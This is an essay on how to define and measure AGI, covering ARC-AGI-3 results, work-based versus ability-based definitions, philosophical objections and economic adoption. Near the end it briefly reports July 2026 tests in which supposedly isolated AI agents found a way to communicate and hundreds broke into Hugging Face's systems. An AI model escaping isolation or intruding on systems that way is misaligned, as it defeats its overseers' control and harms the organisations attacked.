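When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 per cent in November, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

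The lower figures come from the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher figures come from a setup adapted to use the developer's memory features for its own model. Astra could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software compressed long histories to fit. OpenAI had argued for a similar setup in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* in July, pointing out that commercial developers optimise such software for each model.

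Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this is wrong because Astra's score came from the adapted setup and GPT-5.6's from the standard one, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. Like for like, the score still rose enormously, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months.

The standard setup gives a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because a human player doesn't lose their train of thought after every move, and the setup's memory features were not strategies for these particular games. With those features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even an AI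 that solved the games would need more exploration than a person.

Astra's efficiency is less impressive when measured by cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that counting only actions was an "opinionated decision", because time, computing and data are also resources. An AI that learns "as efficiently as a human" by number of actions may still cost much more per game.

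ARC Prize had said from the start that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much messier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found Astra impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and he thought the key question was how robust its new ability was.

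Another reason for caution is that ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests long-term memory storage, the ability in Hendrycks's definition on which GPT-5 scored zero. The foundation designs its games so that people can finish them in about 20 minutes, and a system can manage for that long by keeping everything in its context window or its notes. Learning a trade takes months, and the learner has to retain what happened in the first week. The foundation's definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, so its games sample only the quickest of those skills. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will concentrate on inventing new ideas.

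### Abilities as proxies for work

Defenders of work-based definitions can reply that mental abilities matter mostly because of what people do with them. An employer gives applicants a reasoning test because trying each one out in the job for a year would be too expensive. An employer who can watch the work itself learns little more from the test.

The reply is stronger for machines than for people because, as Fourati notes, people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. When abilities are this uneven, a high score on one is poor evidence about another, and a high total is poor evidence about any particular job. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that their score does not directly predict automation.

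They could answer that a work test only covers the jobs somebody thought to include, whereas a list of abilities may help predict where a system will fail next. For example, if a system without long-term storage does break down on work that lasts for weeks, as they claim, the ability test will have identified a limit that a collection of two-hour jobs would miss. But this is a prediction about work, so checking it means giving systems longer jobs. If the workarounds are good enough, few employers will care that systems rely on them.

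This reply works less well against Chollet's definition, because a system that learns quickly should also be able to do jobs that don't exist yet, which a list of today's jobs can't include. But an employer may not need a fast learner. If a company can train a model for each occupation in advance, at a cost it can recover from millions of customers, the system can do most paid work even if it learns less efficiently than a child. Such a system would meet a work-based definition but not Chollet's. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that better scaffolds can automate more tasks and be economically valuable without necessarily being progress towards AGI.

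### Whether human intelligence is general

Both rival definitions take human intelligence as their example of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, reject that example in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution specialised people for the tasks that kept our ancestors alive, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't see what we lack. Chess feels harder to us than walking, though it is easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary software beats him, so on their account he is good at chess only compared with other people.

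Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every possible environment. In their view, the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

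Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right about the fraction of possible problems that humans can solve, but this weakens the definitions less than they suggest. Most possible problems are of no interest to anyone, and a plumber who can also cook, argue and learn Portuguese is general in the ordinary sense of the word, even if he can't echolocate. Chollet had already described human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. But generality comes in degrees, so the phrase looks like normal usage.

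Their alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. They prefer to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach. They criticise OpenAI's work-based definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. But measuring speed of adaptation also requires a set of tasks, and somebody has to decide which ones are important.

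Any "human level" is measured on chosen tasks, and the choice of tasks can determine the result. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of its games, but it considers a game only if at least two of the ten people who try it finish every level, and sends the others back to their designers. The 100 per cent therefore results from how the foundation selects games, and is not a discovery about people. If it had kept only games that software could solve and people could not, the human score would be zero. Hendrycks's list is also based on human abilities, and it caps the marks for each. A model that knows far more facts than any graduate can't get more than 10 for general knowledge, so its extra knowledge can't make up for lacking an ability that nearly every graduate has.

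Work-based definitions also depend on a list of tasks, and the jobs on it developed around what people can do. But employers and customers determined most of that list by what they chose to pay for, long before anyone wanted to use it to test a machine.

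## The objection that a work-based definition changes the question

Employers didn't create paid jobs to test machines, but critics say that success at those jobs answers a different question from the one people were asking about intelligence. Turing expected a similar objection when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a game. Critics may mean any of five things by this objection, and answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

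### Good work without intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse as sensibly as a person yet had no intelligence. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines programmers listing every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, then storing the list in the machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Each time the judge replies, the machine repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. It would do well in any one-hour Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand.

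A test based on work has the same problem as one based on conversation. Block argues that an intelligent being's senses could work like a film camera, delivering only a finite number of different pictures in a given time. Programmers could then, in principle, prepare a response to every possible situation. A robot using their list would behave as intelligently as a person everywhere, including at work, but it would only be looking up answers.

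John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had reached a related conclusion by imagining himself as the machine. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system does, including the rulebook and the scraps of paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

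The best reply is that a work-based definition makes a claim about what a system can do, and neither Searle nor Block denies that claim. Searle argues against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His argument doesn't imply that the man in the room would give bad answers, and a company could employ him to write its Chinese correspondence. Block explicitly says his machine has the capacity to respond sensibly. He contrasts it with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because somebody at the other end is listening to the questions.

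Nilsson offered his employment test as a way to find out whether machines are intelligent, but anyone who uses this reply can no longer say that a machine that passes is intelligent by definition. Success at work can still be good evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the two sides of a conversation type 1,000 words between them from a vocabulary of 10,000. That allows 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, most of them nonsense, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that copes with requests nobody foresaw must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block can accept this, since he needs the machine only to be conceivable to show that behaviour isn't what "intelligent" means.

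In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he seems brilliant even though the grandmasters choose every move. A company could similarly sell "AI" work and secretly pass the difficult parts to people. The condition of minimal supervision excludes this, provided that testers know about the people. Testers can therefore ignore how a machine thinks, but they have to check how much human labour went into the output.

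### One name for several measurements

Bridgman's strict rule was that each way of measuring something defines a separate concept. If he was right, a system that passes Nilsson's employment test, gets full marks on Hendrycks's ten abilities and learns new games as fast as a person has met three standards that share only the name "AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes a similar view of "Levels of AGI", *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's tests, describing them as three separate quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

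Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the point mathematically. A claim that some system is AGI has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the family of tasks, how much each task counts, how to score the results and what resources the system may use. Majumdar measures generality by an average:

G = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here Π is the score that system A gets on a task τ with a budget B of time, computing and other resources, and E is the average over tasks drawn in the proportions μ. Suppose a system always succeeds at written work and always fails at telephone work. G is 0.9 if written work makes up 90 per cent of the mix and 0.5 if it makes up half, although the system hasn't changed.

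Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. How worrying this is depends on the kind of change. If scores run from 0 to 1, shifting 1 per cent of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01, so it can affect whether a system passes only if its score is close to the pass mark. But slightly altering every task, for instance by rewording each brief, could in principle sharply lower every score.

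Defining AGI as passing a particular test also means that the test can't be wrong. Block points out that if intelligence just is passing the Turing test, nobody can ask whether a machine failed for some irrelevant reason. The psychologist Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes this line in discussing the circularity of intelligence testing.

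Bridgman's rule produces too many concepts, however. According to *Operationism again*, Bertrand Russell objected in 1928 that it would make lengths measured with two different rulers into two concepts, or even lengths that one person measures with the same ruler at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the philosopher Carl Hempel added that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature. It is more sensible to separate a concept from any one way of measuring it. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feed, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. Similarly, someone can define AGI as the ability to do most human work and treat a given set of tasks as a fallible test of that ability. Critics can then say that the test is bad, and its designers can improve it.

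However, Russell's argument doesn't show that work, mental abilities and speed of learning are the same thing. Under Bridgman's condition, their measures can share a name only if the results agree, and a slow learner trained in advance for every occupation would do well on work but badly on speed of learning. Anyone judging whether a system is AGI should therefore say which measure they used. This applies equally to ability-based and learning-based definitions, so it is no reason to prefer them.

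### Moving the bar in both directions

People often accuse sceptics of raising the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it, a habit known as the "AI effect". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it, in order to keep humanity special. Chess mattered much less to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. There was little news coverage when GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025.

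Supporters of AI can also lower the bar. Musser says the field once redrew the line between people and machines to keep the two apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase it. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell jokes and play office politics. Definitions of AGI later dropped physical work. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, from any task a human can do at a computer to most of the economically valuable ones. Both changes make AGI easier to reach, though the history is less tidy, since Nilsson was already counting paid jobs in 2005.

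A change in either direction can be reasonable. Chess programs turned out to be very narrow, so researchers had reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. The newsletter essay *Summits and Goalposts* calls such milestones "false summits" and considers the usual accusation of moving the goalposts too hasty. Dropping physical work can also be reasonable if the question is what will happen to office jobs. People can also change the definition for bad reasons, such as a company's wish to announce a triumph or a critic's wish to rescue a failed prediction. Hofstadter's explanation concerns people's motives, so it doesn't show that any particular revision is a mistake.

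Sometimes the standard for AGI seems to change although nobody has changed their mind. Musser quotes Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, who wants a truly intelligent system to be more compact than we are, to have read far less and to learn much better. This is well above human level, but Bach may always have wanted it. When a machine meets one sceptic's standard, that sceptic stops objecting, while those with higher standards continue. Among companies, the one with the easiest definition is likely to announce success first. The public therefore hears critics' standards rise and companies' standards fall, even if every individual is consistent.

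Defenders of work-based definitions can answer that a written list of jobs is much easier to keep fixed than an idea like "humanlike intelligence". If they publish the list and the pass mark before testing a system, everyone can see if either is changed later. They can still correct mistakes, as long as they apply the corrected version only to later results and keep reporting earlier results under the original.

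The meaning of "economically valuable work" isn't fixed in this way, because AI can change what work is worth. Suppose translation accounts for 2 per cent of all spending on work, and a machine takes it over at a tenth of the price. Unless people buy much more translation, its share of spending, and so the amount it counts towards the definition, falls to about 0.2 per cent. Machines could take over one occupation after another and never reach "most" of the economy's work, because the work they had taken over would no longer be worth much. A definition can avoid this problem by using the jobs and pay of a fixed year. Aguilera Briones cites a similar threshold from forecasting, the ability to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

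### Paid work and valuable work

Fixing a year settles which prices to use, but some critics object to using prices at all. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues group OpenAI's definition with the tests proposed by Nilsson and Suleyman because all three centre on economic value. They say that counting only economically valuable work assumes other work is less valuable. They regard intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes it and expresses approval, as calling it healthy does. They conclude that every definition of AGI contains a judgement about which abilities are worth having, even when its designers present it as purely technical.

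A childminder's afternoon with a child counts as economically valuable work, but a parent's afternoon with the same child does not. Weighting tasks by pay also makes an hour of a corporate lawyer's time count for more than an hour of a care worker's. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes two senses of value that this weighting conflates. Wages and prices reflect how a society's institutions distribute claims on its goods, not whether the results are worth having. Care, friendship and parenting can be deeply valuable even though nobody pays for them.

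Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and argue that researchers should give up AGI as their main goal. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. Their example is OpenAI's emphasis on economic value. In the "illusion of consensus", people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing. In "generality debt", researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should be for. The paper recommends many specific goals instead, chosen with the help of the people AI affects.

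They also consider the reply that a better definition would avoid these traps, and concede that "Levels of AGI" partly avoids them. But they think AGI appeals to researchers largely because it promises one unifying goal, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the word now carries so much hype that a careful definition can't fix the problem.

A defender of the work-based view can accept most of this. A labour ministry that wants to know how many jobs AI could replace should count paid jobs, and doing so doesn't imply that parenting is worthless. A threshold for measuring AI also doesn't have to be the goal of AI research. And since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold that no definition can avoid value judgements, they can't object to the work-based definition merely because it contains a value judgement.

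That reply justifies counting paid work for a particular purpose, but not calling the result "general". The problem is worst when a definition requires "most" work by value, because a system could meet that standard without doing any care work. Designers could reduce the bias by counting hours instead of wages, or by valuing unpaid work at the cost of hiring someone to do it. Morris and colleagues want tests to include things that people value for reasons other than money, even if these are harder to measure. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that this is hard to reconcile with their wish for a clear operational definition.

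Any list of tasks would leave out some activities. When a friend visits someone in hospital, much of the value is that the friend came, and a machine that said the same things would not provide that value. A definition based on output can't cover this, so its supporters should not claim that it covers everything people do for one another.

### Training for the test

A threshold becomes a goal once investors and customers care about it, even if nobody intended it to be one. Developers then train their systems for the test, and a high score stops being good evidence of anything broader. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers chase top benchmark scores for money and reputation, although the scores often predict performance in real use poorly, partly because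 test material leaks into training data. They are somewhat sceptical even of Chollet's ARC tests, which are meant to resist this.

In an example from Science News, OpenAI's o3 model solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that take professional mathematicians hours. But OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had access to the test data while developing o3. Outsiders could no longer be sure what the score meant, although this access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained the model on the problems.

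A test score can mislead if the system has been trained on the test's tasks. Suppose an economy contains 10,000 equally important kinds of task, and a test uses 200 of them, chosen at random. A system that succeeds on 120 of the 200 can probably do about 6,000 of the 10,000. Its developer then trains it on the 80 tasks it failed until it can do them, which raises its score from 60 to 100 per cent. But if the training helps with nothing else, the system can do only about 6,080 of the 10,000 tasks, or about 60.8 per cent.

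Training for the test is less of a problem for work-based definitions than for most tests of intelligence. Training a system on logic puzzles may teach it only to solve logic puzzles, but training it on bookkeeping produces a system that can keep books. If the developer trained it separately for all 10,000 tasks, it could do all the work, and a work-based definition should count it. The problem arises when the developer knows which sample of tasks will be tested, and testers can avoid it by drawing new tasks after the developer has finished the system. Customers order new work every day, so testers won't run out of tasks.

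Even with new tasks, a developer can train a system to produce work that judges like, such as a report that looks thorough but has a mistake in the middle. If the judges always miss the same kind of mistake, they will give new reports the same undeserved marks. Testers would need judges who know the field and have time to check the details. For some work, they could also wait to see the result, such as whether a tax office accepts the return.

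### Scoring the definitions themselves

Many of these problems depend on who picks the tasks and who judges the results. In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for examining this, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, or DAF-AGI. It takes a definition of AGI and asks how well it would serve as a public standard. The definition gets a low, partial or high mark on each of five criteria:

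- *Testability.* Competent people could run a test and agree on the result.
- *Generality.* The definition requires success in very different fields, which nobody can change after seeing the results, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for.
- *Autonomy.* It states whether the system must act on its own. Either answer can earn a high mark, but silence can't.
- *Comparison.* It specifies the standard to beat, such as which humans.
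- *Stability.* The rule keeps its meaning over time, and any revision applies only to later results.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The audit gives no mark, since a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it. Aguilera Briones also does not add up the five marks, because a total would hide the differences between them.

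| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

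The audit rates the charter no higher than "partial" on anything. The charter gives no way to check whether a system is "highly autonomous", and it doesn't specify which human workers AI is compared with or how good the work must be. The audit adds that OpenAI wrote the definition, can revise it internally and could gain from either verdict, since announcing AGI may attract investors and denying it may keep regulators away. The charter doesn't appoint anyone to certify the result.

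Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to a claim that AGI has already arrived, because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only the definitions in the table's first row could certify that claim, and only if everyone accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The verdict under economic definitions was "indeterminate", for lack of evidence that AI could replace workers across the economy. "Levels of AGI" placed the systems at its lowest general level, and neither the ability-based nor the learning-based definition certified them as AGI. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so these verdicts don't apply to GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

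The result is a useful illustration, but it was close to inevitable. Aguilera Briones composed both the claim, using arguments in circulation, and the one definition it satisfied, and both rely on performance on selected tasks. Aguilera Briones also chose the other definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that this makes the exercise a plausibility argument rather than a validation.

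Other scorers might well give different marks. *A Definition of AGI* gets a high mark for testability, which requires a result that others can reproduce. But it has no fixed exam, so "partial" seems at least as fair. Until several people score the same definitions independently, the criteria are more useful as a checklist than as a way to rank definitions.

### Which objections succeed

Block's and Searle's arguments defeat the use of a work-based definition to conclude that a system has a mind or understands what it is doing. Nilsson's test is open to this objection if it is meant to define intelligence. The objection does not apply to RAND's definition, which concerns only whether a system can do the work.

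The definition can withstand changing standards and training for the test if its supporters fix the kinds of task, the pass mark and the judges in advance, and keep the actual test tasks secret until the system is finished. OpenAI's charter includes none of these safeguards, so as it stands it can't settle a dispute about whether AGI has arrived.

Agreeing on a list of tasks in advance does not fully answer the objection about unpaid work, because a list can stay fixed and still leave out care. Supporters have to widen the list or claim less for it. Agreement about tasks also cannot make work, mental abilities and learning a single quantity, so a system can correctly be judged AGI by the work it can do and not AGI by how it learns.

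## The view that no single threshold matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, think that very little would happen next even if a system passed an AGI test whose tasks, pass mark and judges everyone had agreed on. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first explosion made it obvious that the bomb worked, and its use soon helped to end a war. They expect AGI to have no such obvious moment and no immediate effect, so they call a company's declaration of AGI "not an actionable event".

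The announcements about GPT-6 Astra fit this description. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither he nor Brockman specified a definition or a test. A haulage company could not have learned from their statements whether Astra could plan its routes.

### Why electricity took decades to change factories

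In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it, which takes decades for a technology with many uses. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that a technology's effects are small.

Factories are the standard example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved them little. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor.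 They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings and switch off idle machines. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays with AI while companies develop useful products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and while governments settle the law. For example, an accountancy firm with a system that can prepare a client's accounts alone would still have to decide who checks them and how to train juniors who no longer learn by preparing accounts. Courts and insurers may need years of cases to establish who pays if the accounts are wrong. Clients may also want several clean audits before they trust the results. A better model could shorten some of these delays, but it couldn't change the law on liability.

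Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to competition between countries. They expect knowledge of how to build AI to spread quickly, so the country that uses AI most effectively should gain more than the country that builds AGI first.

The economist Pascual Restrepo also separates the arrival of AGI from its effects. In Restrepo (2025), AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, but the economy automates the essential work only as computing power grows. Workers' share of national income eventually approaches zero, though knowing when AGI arrives helps little in predicting when this happens.

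Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the argument about adoption but expect AI to keep improving quickly. They point out that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They criticise people who stop at that observation, because governments could also look for faster ways to test drugs. If so, when AI transforms medicine depends partly on regulators, and nobody could work out the date by testing an AI system.

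### Whether the work-based definition describes an AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor think OpenAI's definition would be useful if anyone could apply it, because AI that outperformed people at most valuable work would matter. But they call testing for this in a laboratory a "category error", because how well AI does a job depends on the world as well as the system. For example, AI can't replace a medical researcher, however capable it is, because society won't let it run large medical experiments on people by itself.

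Nilsson's amendment and DeepMind's principle about potential largely answer this objection, because both count work that a system could do even if nobody lets it. However, simulations leave out much of what makes real jobs difficult, so testers may not find out whether a system meets the definition until an employer lets it try the job.

### Competence and coordination

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) keep thresholds but tie them to changes in the economy. The accompanying paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), begins by observing that most tests compare one AI with one person, whereas the competitors in a market are organisations.

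Imas and colleagues divide ability into competence, which is how well an agent does tasks such as coding, and coordination, which is how well it works with others. Greater competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel out the benefits of dividing the work.

Imas and colleagues give the example of an imaginary economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 for each. Firms need both skills, so the model defines a firm's competence as the harmonic mean of its average scores for the two. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 for both skills and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It gives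 human teams an advantage over copies of a single AI model, which all have the same weaknesses.

Some evidence for this comes from real people. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes a test of 100 people in six fields, including mathematics, science and culture. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. A person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, which is surprising because a century of intelligence tests found the opposite.

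The coordinators would do worst on any individual test, but they have a coordination score of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else. If *c* is a firm's average coordination score, the size at which it produces most per worker is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

The equation gives a best firm size of 6 workers when *c* is 0.75, about 17 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. Once *c* reaches 1, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Above that point, one giant AI firm could take over a large enough market. Imas and colleagues admit that the equation is somewhat ad hoc, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

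They say current AI is well short of this threshold. They cite an estimate that a team's output is proportional to the number of AI agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many agents produce only about four times as much. The estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason to use many agents.

### Why pay might fall before jobs disappear

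"Minimal AGI", in this model, at least matches the average person working alone in both competence and coordination. It doesn't beat the best human at every task, and its coordination is below 1. In the example, its competence is 1.69 and its coordination is 0.78. A human team with a competence of 5 is far more productive, so an ordinary company can still outperform an AI that is "human-level" compared with individuals.

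In this economy, the AI lowers people's pay without putting anyone out of work. Before it arrives, coders and writers earn 4.15 each, partly because there are only twelve of them and customers want more than they can produce. Anyone can run another copy of the AI for 1, so new AI firms enter the market until the product's price falls by about a third, to what it costs them to make. Human teams have to match that price, so coders' and writers' pay falls to 2.90 and coordinators' pay falls from 2.41 to 1.30. Everyone keeps working because people who leave work get only 0.25. This is why Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure.

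If the AI then becomes better than every human at both tasks, while its coordination stays the same, coders and writers earn 0.39. Coordinators earn 0.48, because AI firms need someone to organise the work.

Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In another version of the example, people can get 1 by leaving work, and the AI scores 4 for both coding and writing. As the AI's coordination rises from 0.80 to about 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human firms, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero. The AI meets the definition of minimal AGI both before and after this drop, which therefore doesn't coincide with any of the model's named thresholds. Where the drop happens depends on wages and the price of computing as well as on the AI.

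This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no definition of AGI marks the moment of change, but it weakens their case for expecting gradual change. They say existing companies need time to reorganise, whereas in this model new AI firms can undercut those companies. The model compares economies after everyone has adjusted, so it can't show how long the adjustment takes. New firms also need licences, insurance and customers who trust them. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and that regulation or shortages of computing power could prevent a giant AI firm from emerging.

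### What labour-market studies can show so far

The studies that Imas and colleagues review find little change across the economy. Chatbots have barely affected average earnings or hours, and only 3 to 7 per cent of the value of the time saved went to workers as higher pay. But much of this evidence predates AI agents.

The effects on young workers look larger. Employment of junior staff in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent, depending on the study, mainly because employers hired fewer junior staff. Starting pay fell by 4.2 per cent. Employment and pay held steady or rose for senior staff. This fits the idea that experienced people are valuable partly because they can coordinate others.

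These figures don't clearly support the prediction that wages fall first, since junior employment fell by a larger percentage than starting pay. This may be because pay can adjust freely in the model, while real employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut salaries. But the figures come from studies with different methods, so they don't refute the prediction either.

Employment figures also cannot show how capable AI is. If employment stays steady, AI may be unable to do the work, or companies may not have reorganised around it yet. AI may also have lowered pay without eliminating jobs, as in the 14-person economy. Where junior hiring has fallen, researchers still have to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy.

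### Why AI might spread faster than electric motors

A factory owner had to buy and install electric motors, whereas a company that already uses an AI service can switch to a new model within days of its release. This removes one source of delay, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that computing and the internet also took decades to spread through the economy. Software was already cheap to copy, but companies still had to reorganise their work to benefit from it.

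A more important difference is that capable AI could help with its own adoption. It could write the software that connects it to a company's records, or teach staff how to use it. An AI like the one Amodei describes could use the same keyboard and programs as a remote employee, so the company might hardly need to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. But if a system could do complex work in many fields with minimal supervision, it would need much less help to fit into a company than past technologies did. The comparison with electrification becomes weaker once AI crosses the work-based threshold, so that threshold may matter more than they allow.

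Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and policymakers in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund to expect "significant, rapid change" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). His company would profit from rapid adoption, so his confidence is weak evidence that change will be fast.

AI that automates AI research might speed up progress even more. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that this could cause sudden changes and that people need early warning of it, but noted that definitions of AGI don't capture it. Kapoor and colleagues now test for it. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that those agents couldn't replace researchers, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research that people direct.

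The argument about slow adoption is weakest for dangers that don't depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to change, and argue that people can keep control by limiting its power. Such limits can fail, as they did in cybersecurity tests in July 2026 that Imas and colleagues describe. About 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during testing, so slow adoption by businesses offered no protection. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also thinks AI's uneven abilities make AGI a poor marker of danger. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he says AI may already have dangerous capabilities.

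### Clear from afar, vague on arrival

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to a destination that is clear from afar and vague on arrival. A driver 300 miles from London can follow the signs without knowing where the city begins. In the suburbs, the driver may be unable to say which street is the first in London, though London still exists. In the same way, people can disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if the term was useful when every system was far from qualifying. In 2005, people could use "AGI" to distinguish what Goertzel and Legg wanted to build from a chess computer without defining an exact boundary.

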